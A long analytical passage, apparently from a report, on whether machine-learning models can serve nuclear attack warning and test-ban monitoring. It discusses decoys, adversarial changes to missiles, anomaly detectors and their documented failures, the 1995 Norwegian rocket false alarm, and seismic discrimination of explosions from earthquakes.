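Russia's Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile, is also hard to interpret because its plume contains none of the evidence that suggested its first strike was not nuclear. Russia fired it at Ukraine with conventional payloads in November 2024 and January 2026, according to Focus.ua's *Де стоять РЛС, здатні зафіксувати пуск ракет "Орешник" и "Новатор"*, and again in May 2026, possibly two at once. In Doyle's *Explainer-How the US tracks ballistic missile launches*, the analyst William Alberque says the first strike raised no fear of a nuclear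 attack because there were no signs that Russia was moving warheads or preparing other forces, and the directorate that looks after its nuclear weapons was not involved.

Cruise missiles lack most of the infrared signature of ballistic missiles. After a brief boost, they fly low through the atmosphere on a much cooler engine, and Báo Mới's *Châu Âu bất lực, Ukraine phụ thuộc hoàn toàn vào hệ thống*, a Vietnamese news report, says American infrared warning satellites cannot track them. Russia's Burevestnik cruise missile uses nuclear power for very long range. Training data from ballistic missiles contains nothing comparable. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the usual measure of concept shift fails when new inputs fall outside the training range, because those inputs had no old meaning to compare with the new one.

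### Why decoys are hard to recognise in space

Gravity pulls on an object of mass m with a force of GMm/r², where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Earth and r the distance from its centre. Dividing the force by m gives the acceleration:

a = GM / r²

The object's mass has dropped out, so a half-kilogram balloon and a 500-kilogram warhead released together follow the same path. In air, drag slows an object by

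a = ρ v² C A / (2m)

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, C a number that depends on the shape, and A the frontal area. If the balloon and the warhead have the same size and shape, the balloon slows down 1,000 times as fast. But ρ is practically zero for most of the flight. The American Physical Society's panel estimates that the atmosphere strips away light decoys only in about the last ten seconds before the warhead explodes.

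Until then, a model has to rely on features such as radar echo, temperature and wobble, and the attacker can alter all of these. The panel says balloons of aluminium-coated plastic can mimic a warhead's radar, infrared and visible signatures. The attacker can also disguise the warhead as a decoy, for instance by putting it inside a balloon, or scatter objects that all look different so that none stands out.

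Suppose there are N decoys and one warhead. For an object with the measured features x,

P(warhead | x) = p_w(x) / (p_w(x) + N p_d(x))

where p_w(x) and p_d(x) are how common those features are among warheads and among decoys. If the two match exactly and N is 19, the answer is 1 in 20 for every object. More training data would not change that, because there is nothing to learn. Even a feature ten times as common among warheads as among decoys would raise the probability only to 10/29, or about 34 percent.

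### The dispute over interception

The best-known public study of this problem is *Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000). The Union of Concerned Scientists and a security programme at MIT brought together the eleven physicists and engineers who wrote it. They assumed that a state able to build a long-range missile could build countermeasures of similar sophistication. A critic objected that this put no limit on the attacker's technical skill. But American intelligence agencies had judged in 1999 that emerging missile states would probably have countermeasures by the time they flight-tested their missiles.

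The American Physical Society's panel reached a similar conclusion about the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, the interceptors in Alaska and California that protect the United States. The interceptors had hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999, and as of 2021 no test had included complex countermeasures. When testers used decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor in advance to use the difference. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (2019) likewise found no realistic decoys in tests through 2018. Recordings of these tests would make poor training data, because a model could label every object correctly from brightness alone.

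Defence officials disputed the study when its first edition appeared. In Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against ‘realistic’ ICBM threats* (2022), a Missile Defense Agency spokesman said the system had intercepted two intercontinental-range targets since 2017 in realistic tests and picked out the warheads despite countermeasures. The agency and its supporters have also argued that secrecy leaves outside critics with old and inaccurate data. Frederick Lamb, the panel's chair, replied that public information was enough for general conclusions of this kind.

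Some of the disagreement is about what "countermeasures" means. The Pentagon's testing office says the system can defend against a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures. The panel accepts that it may have some capability against these, but doubts that it can handle realistic decoys. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the JASON group, which advises the Pentagon and can see classified material, concluded in 2010 that an attacker could in principle field countermeasures that the defence couldn't handle at any reasonable extra cost. This makes it hard to attribute the panel's view to a lack of classified information.

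The American Physical Society (2022) announced technical errors in the first edition, but they were in the section on intercepting missiles while their motors burn, not the one on decoys, and the argument about decoys remains in the 2025 revision. In October 2026, two of the panel's chairs wrote in War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that the discrimination problem was still unsolved. Supporters of missile defence argue, for example in the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*, that better technology has made a comprehensive shield more achievable than it was in the 1980s.

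### What decoys do to warning

An interceptor has to hit the right object, but a warning system mainly has to establish that an attack is under way. A decoy is evidence of an attack because it travels on a missile, and the missile's plume is visible before the decoy separates. The failure of interceptors to pick out warheads is therefore weak evidence that a model would miss the attack.

Decoys can still distort the model's estimate of the attack's size. Suppose ten missiles each release one warhead and 19 balloons. The infrared satellites detect ten plumes, and the radars may track 200 objects. A model that counts radar tracks would greatly overstate the number of warheads. Counting plumes could understate it, because one missile can carry several warheads. The War on the Rocks article gives the example of a limited Russian or Chinese strike in which a dozen missiles carry 60 warheads. The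 mismatch between plumes and radar tracks could do more damage than a wrong count, because a model trained on false alarms may have learned that disagreement between infrared and radar data means an error. It would then lower its score during a real attack.

An attacker could also interfere with the sensors. According to the American Physical Society's panel, a one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would create a cloud of ionised gas more than 400 kilometres across. In American research from 1963, far thinner and smaller clouds caused average tracking errors of four kilometres and made the apparent size of radar echoes vary by a factor of 10,000. Ionised gas also absorbs radar signals. The absorption falls with the square of the radar's frequency, so it is about 500 times weaker at 10 gigahertz than at the 0.43 gigahertz typical of early-warning radars. A model trained on clean echoes from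 early-warning radars would receive inputs unlike anything in its training data. The explosion would be unmistakable evidence of an attack, but only if the model or its operators received data from the separate sensors that detect nuclear explosions.

### A change that the opponent chooses

An adversary can choose the change to its missiles or decoys that most increases the model's miss rate, whereas sensors age and cloud patterns vary from year to year without regard to the model. If m(c) is the miss rate after a change c, and changes occur by chance with probabilities p(c), the expected miss rate is Σ p(c) m(c). Against an opponent who knows the model's weaknesses, it is the maximum of m(c) over all the changes the opponent can make. Suppose five changes are possible, and the model would miss 1, 1, 2, 6 and 40 percent of attacks after them. The expected miss rate is 10 percent if all five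 are equally likely, but 40 percent if an informed opponent chooses the change.

An attacker may not need to know the model in detail to fool it. Adversarial training uses inputs altered slightly to mislead a network, called adversarial examples, and an example built to fool one network often fools another with similar training. Fooling a warning system this way is harder because the attacker has to alter a real missile instead of an image file. The attacker also cannot test variations on the real detector, so keeping the detector secret helps protect it.

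The opponent can also hide the change until the day of the attack. Unlike fraudsters, who reveal their new methods by using them, a state can keep a decoy in storage for decades. The American Physical Society's panel thinks that decoys made to look like warheads might need flight tests, whereas a state could use ground facilities to secretly test balloons that conceal warheads. But a state that skips tests to keep a change secret risks having equipment that doesn't work. In June 2024 North Korea flew what it called three separately guided warheads and a decoy, and South Korean video suggests that the test failed. Weapons also deter only if the other side knows about them. That is one reason for Russia to announce its new missiles, although an announcement doesn't include their sensor signatures.

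### Threat models and retraining

One response is to train on the missiles and decoys that intelligence analysts expect an adversary to have. Lisbeth Gronlund, a member of the *Countermeasures* panel, argues in the Nautilus Institute's *Countermeasures to the Proposed US National Missile Defense System* that development may be invisible. If so, analysts must consider what a country can build as well as what they have seen it build. This protects against surprise, but the assumptions need a limit. If analysts assume that the enemy can make decoys identical to its warheads, no feature separates the two and there is no point in training a model to tell them apart.

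Official threat models have fallen short of this standard. The American Physical Society's panel cites a 2018 finding by congressional auditors that the Missile Defense Agency had developed its own threat models without validation by the Defense Intelligence Agency. It also cites the Pentagon's testing office, which wrote in 2021 that the simulations lagged behind realistic threats in countermeasures, debris, raid sizes and electronic attack. According to Military Times, the Defense Innovation Unit said in a 2026 request that it is still hard to keep threat models current with existing tools. Classification has kept histories of countermeasures rare, as CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* notes, so outsiders can't easily judge how far behind the models are.

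Developers can also retrain the model whenever an adversary flight-tests something new. This works for features that flight tests reveal, such as a motor's brightness and burn time, but the tests provide very few examples. North Korea flew the Hwasong-18 three times in 2023 and apparently considered it operational after the third flight. If developers used all three recordings to evaluate the model and it detected every one, they could say with 95 percent confidence only that its miss rate for that missile was below 63 percent. If they used the recordings for training instead, they would have none left for evaluation.

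### Drift monitors

A drift monitor is a program that compares recent inputs with the training data and alerts engineers when the two differ. It can work without labels, which is useful because, as *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) observes, the correct labels for new inputs are usually unknown. In a warning system, it could reveal an ageing camera, unusual clouds or a new type of rocket in peacetime tests.

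It cannot reveal a change in attacks that have not happened. The mix of inputs is

P(x) = P(x | attack) P(attack) + P(x | no attack) P(no attack)

In peacetime every input comes from the "no attack" class, so the first term is zero. If an adversary replaced all its decoys, P(x | attack) would change, but P(x) would stay the same and the monitor would report no drift.

Even when a monitor detects a change, the inputs may not show which kind it is. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, prior probability shift cannot be distinguished from covariate shift using data alone. Suppose 20 percent of the heat events in the training data were launches, and 80 percent of launches and 10 percent of other events were bright. Bright events therefore made up 24 percent of the total. Later, the monitor finds that they make up 38 percent.

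| Explanation | Share of events that are launches | Chance that a bright event is a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Launches have become more common (prior probability shift) | 40 percent | 84 percent |
| Bright events have become more common, with the same meaning (covariate shift) | 29 percent | 67 percent |

Both explanations fit the unlabelled data perfectly, so engineers need another source, such as radar tracks or launch announcements, to find out which correction to make.

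### Features that are expensive to change

The most durable features are those that an attacker can't change without giving something up. A ballistic missile needs a minimum speed to reach a given range, whatever motor it uses. Ignoring air resistance, the Earth's rotation and the altitude at which the motor burns out, that speed is given by

v² = (2GM / R) × s / (1 + s), with s = sin(D / 2R)

where R is the Earth's radius, D is the distance along the ground and the angle is in radians. For 10,000 kilometres the result is 7.2 kilometres a second, and for 1,000 kilometres it is 3.0. Each kilogram of payload therefore needs nearly six times as much kinetic energy for the longer flight. A faster-burning motor shortens the time available to measure the speed, but the missile still has to reach it. A model that estimates speed and direction should cope better with a new motor than one that has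 memorised the brightness curves of old ones.

An attacker can't change the physics of a long ballistic flight, but it can choose another kind of attack. The American Physical Society's panel lists short-range ballistic missiles launched from ships off the American coast among the ways around US defences. These missiles would need a speed of only about three kilometres a second to travel 1,000 kilometres, so a model that had learned to associate nuclear attack with intercontinental speed would give them a low score. Speed also doesn't distinguish an orbital weapon from a satellite, or a test from an attack with the same missile.

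## Can a model learn peacetime and flag whatever departs from it?

Developers can avoid guessing what an attack will look like by training an anomaly detector, a model that learns what normal peacetime recordings look like and flags those that depart from them. Warning sensors make these recordings every day, so the training data is real and plentiful. A classifier also needs examples of attacks, which developers have to simulate using their estimates of foreign motors and decoys and planners' scripts.

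An anomaly detector's score is less informative than a classifier's because it measures only how unusual an event is, not how likely it is to be an attack. Horowitz and colleagues, who concluded that learning could at best flag behaviour outside the norm, still see a use for anomaly detection. Intelligence analysts can write alerts for indicators they know about, much as antivirus programs look for known malicious code. An anomaly detector can search the same data for odd activity that no alert covers.

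### How detectors score a recording

Every method gives a recording an anomaly score and flags the recording if the score exceeds a threshold. Developers have no attack recordings to tune the threshold on, so they set it by choosing what share of harmless recordings to flag. *CLIF* (2026), a design for detecting attacks on satellite networks, sets each satellite's threshold at the score that only 0.5 percent of its normal recordings exceed. This controls the false-alarm rate but leaves the miss rate unknown.

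The simplest method is background subtraction. For each pixel, a program calculates the average m and the standard deviation σ over recent frames, and the score of a new value x is

A = (x − m) / σ

If the noise follows a bell curve, about one value in 3.5 million exceeds a threshold of 5 standard deviations by chance. A camera with a million pixels that takes a frame every ten seconds would still produce about 2,500 such flags a day, and moving cloud edges would add many more. Programs therefore treat flags as candidates and keep only those that persist and move like an object.

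A one-class method draws a boundary around the normal data. In Deep SVDD, a well-known version, a neural network converts each recording x into a list of numbers z(x), and training pulls the lists for normal recordings towards a fixed centre c. A recording's anomaly score is its squared distance from the centre, |z(x) − c|². The network may learn to place every recording near the centre, including recordings of attacks, so designers have to restrict what it can do.

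An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a recording into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it from them. If x is the recording and x̂ is the rebuilt version, the anomaly score is |x − x̂|². The network is trained on normal recordings, so it should rebuild them well and unusual ones badly. But a network that can rebuild any pattern of clouds may also rebuild the small bright dot of a missile, which would then get a low score.

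A density model estimates a function p(x) that is higher where normal recordings are more common. It scores each recording by −log p(x), so rarer recordings score higher. This looks like the most principled of the four methods because it directly measures how common a recording is.

### Unfamiliar images that score as normal

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that density models can fail badly at flagging unfamiliar data. They trained one on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on new photographs of the same kind and on photographs of house numbers. They scored images in bits per pixel value, where a lower score means the model rates an image as more normal. The new animal and vehicle photographs averaged 3.46 bits, and the house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image has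 3,072 values, so the model gave a typical house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high as that of a typical animal or vehicle photograph.

Two other types of density model made the same mistake. But a model trained on house numbers correctly rated the animals and vehicles as less normal.

Simple images tend to get high densities, whatever data the model was trained on. The most likely single outcome can still be very rare. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but practically every real run has about 600 heads. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) gives a similar account for images, in which the high-density region is so small that its total probability is close to zero, so the model almost never generates images from it.

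One proposed repair, which *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) summarises, is to flag recordings that look too normal as well as those that look too unusual:

A(x) = |−log p(x) − H|

Here H is the average of −log p(x) over normal recordings. For the coin, H is 971 bits, while −log p(x) for all heads is 737 bits. Real runs usually stay within about 18 bits of the average, so all heads stands out clearly. Another fix is to divide p(x) by a measure of how simple the image is, such as how well an ordinary compression program can shrink it.

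Later papers have confirmed the failure but have not agreed on a fix. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) also found it in a diffusion model. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained models usually recognise unfamiliar data better than fully trained ones, although Nalisnick and colleagues had found that stopping training early did not prevent the problem. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, proposes distorting each input before scoring it, with more distortion for inputs that are less similar to a stored set of normal examples.

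*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that the approach itself is flawed, because a better model of normal data can be a worse detector. In its example, normal and unfamiliar values follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. One can calculate that a model correctly centred on 0 gives the unfamiliar value the higher anomaly score in about 86 percent of random pairs. A model centred far below 0 does so in about 92 percent, because it gives higher values higher scores. But that model would almost always fail if the unfamiliar values were centred on −2, and developers of a warning model don't know which side of normal an attack will fall on.

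These experiments used everyday photographs, so they don't show how often a density model would miss a plume among clouds. But they suggest that if an attacker blinded a satellite's camera, a density model might score the blank frames as more normal than any peacetime scene, because they would be very simple images.

### Results on infrared images and satellite orbits

The best published results on infrared images come from a design that uses labelled targets too. Ciocarlan, Le Hégarat-Mascle and Lefebvre (2025), in *Anomaly-Aware YOLO*, modified YOLO, a widely used family of networks for finding objects in images. Their network calculates eight numbers for each place in the image. It adds them up and divides the sum by the average value over the whole image, which gives a number s that averages 8. On the assumption that background values follow an exponential distribution, the probability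 that background alone would produce a value of at least s is

p = e^(−s) (1 + s + s²/2! + … + s⁷/7!)

For s = 30, p is about one in two million, so the place probably contains a target. During training, the network adjusts the eight numbers so that labelled targets stand out from the background.

On SIRST, a public collection of infrared images with small targets, the change raised a small YOLO network's F-score from 96.3 to 97.9 percent. On a harder collection, it raised the score from 85.3 to 92.5 percent. Networks trained on 25 images kept at least 90 percent of their full performance, which is encouraging for a task with so few real examples.

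The method missed more targets than competing methods did when an aerial image contained many large aircraft, because these no longer counted as anomalies. In the formula, if the targets doubled the image's average, s would fall from 30 to 15 and p would rise to about 2 percent. Thirty distant plumes in a frame of a million pixels would probably have little effect on the average, but a close view crowded with warheads and decoys might raise it noticeably.

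*Applying Deep Learning to Anomaly Detection of Russian Satellite Activity* (Kurtenbach, Manly and Metzinger, 2025) applies this approach to strategic warning, looking for signs of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine in public satellite orbit data. The team trained a separate autoencoder for each of 2,544 Russian satellites on four years of data ending in August 2021. The models flagged 0.19 percent of observations from the last six months of that period, 3.01 percent from the six months before the invasion, and 27.83 percent from the two years after it. The team interprets the rise as a change in Russian behaviour before and during the war.

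The evidence for this is weak. The 0.19 percent comes from data the models had trained on, while the later figures come from new data, which autoencoders usually rebuild less well. Flags rose from 671 in August 2021 to 4,297 in September, the first full month after the training data ended. Orbits also change naturally, so the gap between old training data and new observations would have grown even without a war. Running the same test on the satellites of countries that were not preparing for war would help separate these explanations.

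The team also had no confirmed military manoeuvres to test against, so it scored the models by how well they found statistical outliers. Most of the flags in one group came from a small educational satellite built by a university in Samara. Kurtenbach and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis on military exercises, which would provide more cases.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

Even a perfect anomaly detector would flag many harmless events. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Missile Attack’ on Russia Was Just a Science Probe* (1995), a Norwegian spokesman said that 607 research rockets had been launched from the site and that this was the largest. It had four solid-fuel stages, weighed six tons and climbed to about 1,450 kilometres. It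 landed as planned near Spitsbergen and never came within 300 kilometres of Russia.

Norway had notified Russia on 14 December, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects accounts of what followed. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, writes that Russian computers classified the rocket as a combat missile. Its path resembled that of a Trident, the missile American submarines carry. The Russian military also worried about an attack that would begin with a lone missile, whose nuclear explosion high above the country would blind its radars before the main strike. A history by EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, says that Russian doctrine reportedly gave President Boris Yeltsin ten minutes from detection to decide what to do. Russian observers soon established that the rocket was heading away from the country.

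Experts still disagree about how dangerous this was. Yeltsin said afterwards that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, and Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Pavel Podvig, a leading expert on Russian nuclear forces, rated the danger 3 out of 10 in 2020. He doubted that the alarm had reached Yeltsin and found it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. He also said that Russia's system is not designed to launch in response to a single missile. In a 2005 memo for the academic network PONARS Eurasia, however, he had written that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command, and that the details had never been officially disclosed.

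An anomaly detector trained on the earlier Andøya launches would probably have flagged this one as unusual, which it was, since no rocket from the site had been larger. But the flag would not have helped anyone decide whether it was an attack. Russia determined from the rocket's trajectory that it was not, and could have known this weeks earlier from the launch notice. When Norway launched a similar rocket in January 1999, Russian sensors detected it and the missile forces announced the same day that it posed no threat, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a “Routine” Event This Time*.

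### Other harmless events, and attacks that look routine

Some harmless events remain unusual no matter how much peacetime data a model learns from. A model learns to treat a gas flare as background if it burns at an oil field for years, but new flares start without warning. Wildfires break out in new places every summer. Large meteors are rare and differ in speed, direction and brightness. Pieces of old rockets and satellites re-enter the atmosphere all over the world and leave long, hot trails.

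A harmless object can also behave like a hostile one. *PairWatch* (2026) describes a model that looks for hostile approaches between satellites in public orbital data. The researchers tested it and several other methods on two radar satellites that fly in close formation for scientific purposes. All the methods did little better than guessing, because the two satellites repeatedly approach each other and separate, as a satellite would when inspecting another.

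The model can also miss an attack that begins like a routine event. Nuclear powers regularly move mobile missiles out of their bases, send submarines to sea and launch test missiles. A model trained on years of this activity will treat it as normal, even when it is preparation for war. Egypt used an exercise to disguise its preparations for crossing the Suez Canal in 1973, and Russia described its build-up in Belarus as an exercise before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. An adversary could also enlarge its exercises a little each year. If developers kept retraining the model on recent data, it would gradually learn to treat preparations for an attack as normal.

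People can also make the opposite mistake. Horowitz and colleagues recount that during Able Archer 83, an annual NATO command exercise, Moscow allegedly put forces on higher readiness because it feared a real attack was starting.

### Ten flags a day

Nuclear attacks are so rare that almost every flag would be false. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a warning system examines a million candidate events a day and flags one harmless event in 100,000. That gives ten flags a day, or about 3,650 a year. If there is one attack a century and the detector catches it, the probability that any particular flag is an attack is

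P(attack | flag) = 1 / (1 + 365,000) ≈ 0.0000027

or about three in a million. If attacks came once a decade, it would still be only about three in 100,000.

For half of its flags to be real, the detector could raise only one false flag a century, or one in 36.5 billion events. Showing with 95 percent confidence that its false flag rate was no higher than this would take about 300 years of recordings without a false flag.

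Several flags within minutes can be much stronger evidence of an attack than a single flag. A raid would produce many in that time, whereas ten unrelated flags a day would almost never occur so close together. However, a single harmless cause can also produce several flags, as reflected sunlight probably did on the night of Petrov's false alarm.

### Combining the designs

A hybrid can use an anomaly detector to find candidates and other methods to work out what they are:

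1. The anomaly detector, trained on peacetime, flags unusual events.
2. A program checks each flag against physics and other records. A missile starts from rest and speeds up, whereas a fire stays put and a meteor slows down. The program also looks for a matching launch notice and a radar track.
3. A classifier trained on real launches and simulated attacks labels what remains, and answers "unknown" if the event resembles none of its categories.

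If the checks in the second step rejected 999 of every 1,000 harmless flags in the example, about four a year would remain. About one in 366 of the remaining flags would be an attack, compared with three in a million before the checks. As with infrared and radar reports, the checks have to use evidence different from what the anomaly detector uses.

Low scores in every category are not a reliable basis for answering "unknown", because neural networks can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar events. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a case where rotating a handwritten digit made a network confident that it was a different digit. Developers can also measure how far the event's features lie from those of the training examples, but this is another form of anomaly detection and may have the weaknesses already described.

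Each step can also discard a real attack. If the three steps let through 98, 97 and 95 percent of attacks, and their errors are independent, the whole system catches only about 90 percent. Designers can reduce the risk by sending "unknown" events to the crew and by never ruling out an attack solely because a radar track is missing.

Another hybrid uses weak supervision, which means training on labels that are coarse or unreliable. Developers insert simulated missiles into some real peacetime recordings and label each recording as a whole, without marking the frames that show a missile. Training then reduces

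max(0, 1 − A₁ + A₀)

where A₁ is the highest anomaly score at any moment in a recording with a missile, and A₀ is the highest in one without. The error reaches zero when A₁ exceeds A₀ by at least 1, so the model has to rank a missile above even the strangest harmless moment. Coarse labels also let developers use archive recordings that contain a real launch somewhere, without having to find the exact frames. As with other inserted targets, the model may still learn traces of the insertion.

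| Design | Data needed | Main failure | What a crew can do with the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Simulated attacks and labelled harmless events | Misses attacks unlike the simulated ones | Treat the score as an estimate that depends on the simulated attacks |
| Anomaly detector | Peacetime recordings | Flags harmless novelties and misses attacks that look routine | Investigate the event, but not conclude that it is an attack |
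| Three-step hybrid | Both of the above, plus launch notices and radar tracks | Any step can discard a real attack | See which checks an event passed, and examine the unknown ones |
| Weak supervision | Real recordings, some with simulated missiles inserted | Learns traces of the insertion | Go straight to the most suspicious moment |

The wording on the screen matters too. Horowitz and colleagues note that Petrov's system displayed "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellite had measured a flash. Displaying "flash" would make people less likely to accept the machine's interpretation without question, but a crew with only minutes to act would then have to interpret the flash themselves.

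## How did test-ban monitoring learn to tell explosions from earthquakes?

Seismologists learned to tell underground nuclear explosions from earthquakes by comparing recordings of known tests with recordings of earthquakes, and by using physics to work out which differences should hold elsewhere. Machine-learning models now do some of this work. Of the fields where researchers have real nuclear data, test-ban monitoring is the closest to attack warning, and its researchers publish much of what they find, including their errors.

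The CTBTO, the organisation that verifies the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, runs a worldwide network of seismic stations and other sensors called the International Monitoring System.

### Two thousand tests at a few sites

Oancea, Kung and colleagues, in *Enhancing the Nuclear Explosions Waveform Repository*, describe a collection that lists all 2,157 nuclear explosions between 1945 and 2017. Of these, 518 were in the atmosphere and 8 under water, which leaves 1,631 underground (their poster prints 1,931, which does not match its total). The collection has seismic recordings of 1,109 explosions. Most tests took place before modern digital networks existed, so many of the recordings were digitised from analogue traces. Rodd and Price, in *Dataset Release and Quality Control Review of Livermore Nevada Network (LNN) Recordings*, describe the shortage of digital recordings from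 the peak years of testing as an obstacle to research.

The tests also offer limited variety, because states conducted hundreds of them at the same few sites. Only North Korea has declared a test since India and Pakistan did in 1998.

### Waves from a push and waves from a slip

An underground explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in all directions. This produces mainly P waves, in which the rock moves back and forth along the direction of travel, as air does in a sound wave. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other along a fault. This produces strong S waves, in which the rock moves from side to side. P waves travel faster, so they reach a seismic station first.

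One long-standing test compares two measures of an event's size. The body-wave magnitude, mb, is measured from P waves that pass through the Earth's interior with a period of about one second. The surface-wave magnitude, Ms, is measured from much slower vibrations that travel along the surface, with periods of around 20 seconds. Both scales are logarithmic, so one unit means a factor of ten in amplitude. At the same mb, earthquakes usually have a larger Ms than explosions, partly because a fault slip covers a larger area and lasts longer than an explosion, which produces more slow vibrations. But according to *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion* (2015), the rule is based on observation and its physical basis is still not fully understood.

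The other main test is the ratio of P-wave to S-wave amplitude at a single station. Walter, Dodge and colleagues give a clear example from Nevada in *Body-Wave Methods of Distinguishing between Explosions, Collapses, and Earthquakes*. A station in Utah, about 300 kilometres away, recorded a 138-kiloton nuclear test in 1982 and an earthquake in 1993, both of magnitude 5.7. The earthquake recording shows a strong S wave guided by the Earth's crust, which is missing from the explosion recording. The ratio works best at frequencies above about two vibrations a second.

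Both tests become harder for small events. Below a magnitude of about 3.5, background noise usually hides the slow vibrations, so Ms can't be measured reliably. The P/S ratio still works for smaller events, but only nearby stations record them well, and at those stations the P and S waves overlap. If P waves travel at 6 kilometres a second and S waves at 3.5, the S wave arrives 36 seconds after the P wave at a station 300 kilometres away, but only 2.4 seconds after it at 20 kilometres.

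The ratio also depends on the rock between the event and the station. A wave of frequency f that travels a distance r at speed v loses amplitude by a factor of

e^(−πfr / Qv)

in addition to the loss from spreading out. Q is a number that describes how well the rock transmits vibrations. For an S wave with f = 3 per second, r = 300 kilometres and v = 3.5 kilometres a second, the factor is 0.26 if Q is 600 and 0.07 if Q is 300. The same earthquake would therefore have an S wave nearly four times weaker in the second region and look more like an explosion. Walter and colleagues correct for this with measurements of each region's rock. A neural network trained in one region has no such correction unless someone supplies it.

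### Quarry blasts in Utah

Utah has many earthquakes and quarry blasts, often close together. Linville, Pankow and Draelos (2019), in *Deep Learning Models Augment Analyst Decisions for Event Discrimination*, trained two types of neural network to tell them apart, using 13,313 events that analysts had labelled between 2012 and 2017. The networks received 90-second spectrograms, which show how strong the vibration is at each frequency over time. They labelled about 96 percent of single-station recordings correctly, and about 98 percent of events when they combined several stations.

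The team then reviewed the 120 events where both networks disagreed with the analysts' label. The networks were right in 70 percent of these cases, and correcting the labels raised accuracy to 99.1 percent. This figure may be slightly too high, because the team reviewed only these disagreements, so a mistake shared by an analyst and both networks still counts as correct. Analysts had based some of their wrong labels on the time of day and the location, since quarries usually blast during working hours. A model given the time and location could easily have learned the same shortcut.

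Linville and colleagues split the events at random, so the test set came from the same mines and stations as the training set. They expect that new mines or blasting methods may require retraining. The networks were usually as confident when they disagreed with the analysts as when they agreed, so a confidence threshold would not reliably pick out the cases that need a human check.

### The loss in a new region

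In *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested how well a model works in a region it was not trained on. They used chemical explosions and earthquakes from four places in the western United States.

| Region | Explosions | Earthquakes | Explosion recordings | Earthquake recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 5 | 110 | 149 | 2,216 |
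| Wyoming | 21 | 19 | 4,394 | 3,297 |
| Mount St. Helens | 23 | 91 | 1,652 | 26,751 |
| Salton Sea, California | 41 | 76 | 2,307 | 4,047 |

Six of the 76 California earthquakes in the official list were mislabeled explosions. To get more training data, the team reused each explosion recording 21 times with slightly different starting points, which gave 178,059 explosion examples from the same 90 explosions.

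The team compared three models: a neural network that received the recordings, a model that used only the P/S ratio, and one that combined the two. It measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen explosion a higher score than a randomly chosen earthquake. In familiar regions, the network and the combined model both reached 0.99, while the P/S ratio alone reached 0.872. Adding the P/S ratio to the network therefore showed no benefit in those regions.

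The team then trained on three regions and tested on the fourth, repeating this for every region. The network and the combined model both did significantly worse than before, while the P/S ratio did only slightly worse. The combined model did best in each held-out region. The ratio gave it information about explosions that the network had not extracted from the recordings.

Later work treats this loss as normal. *Physics-Aware Machine Learning for Seismic and Volcanic Signal Interpretation* (2026) argues that training data in seismology usually differ from real conditions, and recommends testing on stations, periods and whole regions excluded from training. Kharita and Denolle (2025), in *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination in the Pacific Northwest*, used about 200,000 recordings of earthquakes, explosions, noise and surface events such as landslides. Their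 best networks were more than 92 percent accurate on data similar to the training data. They also tested the networks on surface events from around the world and on blasts recorded at close range, and concluded that the networks can monitor surface events in other regions.

Developers can also retrain a model on data from the new region, a form of domain adaptation. Linville (2023), in *Effective U.S. Event Classification Through Model Ensembling*, points out that this requires a catalogue of events from that region. A state testing secretly at a new site would not provide one. Linville instead studied groups of models that leave unfamiliar signals unclassified.

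### A global model with few nuclear explosions

A network that recognises nuclear explosions has far fewer recordings of them to learn from than of earthquakes. The conference abstract *Machine Learning Methods to Catalog Nuclear Sources From Diverse, Widely Distributed Sensors* describes an early training set with 149,326 recordings of earthquakes and 3,523 of nuclear explosions. The network trained on it used only P waves, because nuclear explosions often have no visible S wave to label.

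In *Global Nuclear Explosion Discrimination Using a Convolutional Neural Network*, Barama, Williams and colleagues (2023) trained a convolutional neural network to tell earthquakes, underground nuclear explosions and noise apart. It identified more than 95 percent of the signals in its validation set. According to the preprint, *Global nuclear blast discrimination using a convolutional neural network*, noisy recordings made the network less accurate, so the team excluded them. This shrank the training set and removed weak signals like those a small secret test would produce.

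A 2025 follow-up, Barama and Kong's *Global and Regional Explosion Discrimination*, adapted the network to stations closer to the explosions. It also kept each test location entirely in either the training or the test data, so that the network could not succeed by recognising a familiar site. Accuracy was about 90 percent, down from 95 percent. The drop may come partly from this stricter split and partly from the closer stations, where recordings vary more. Adding more features from seismology, such as how quickly the vibrations die away, helped only slightly.

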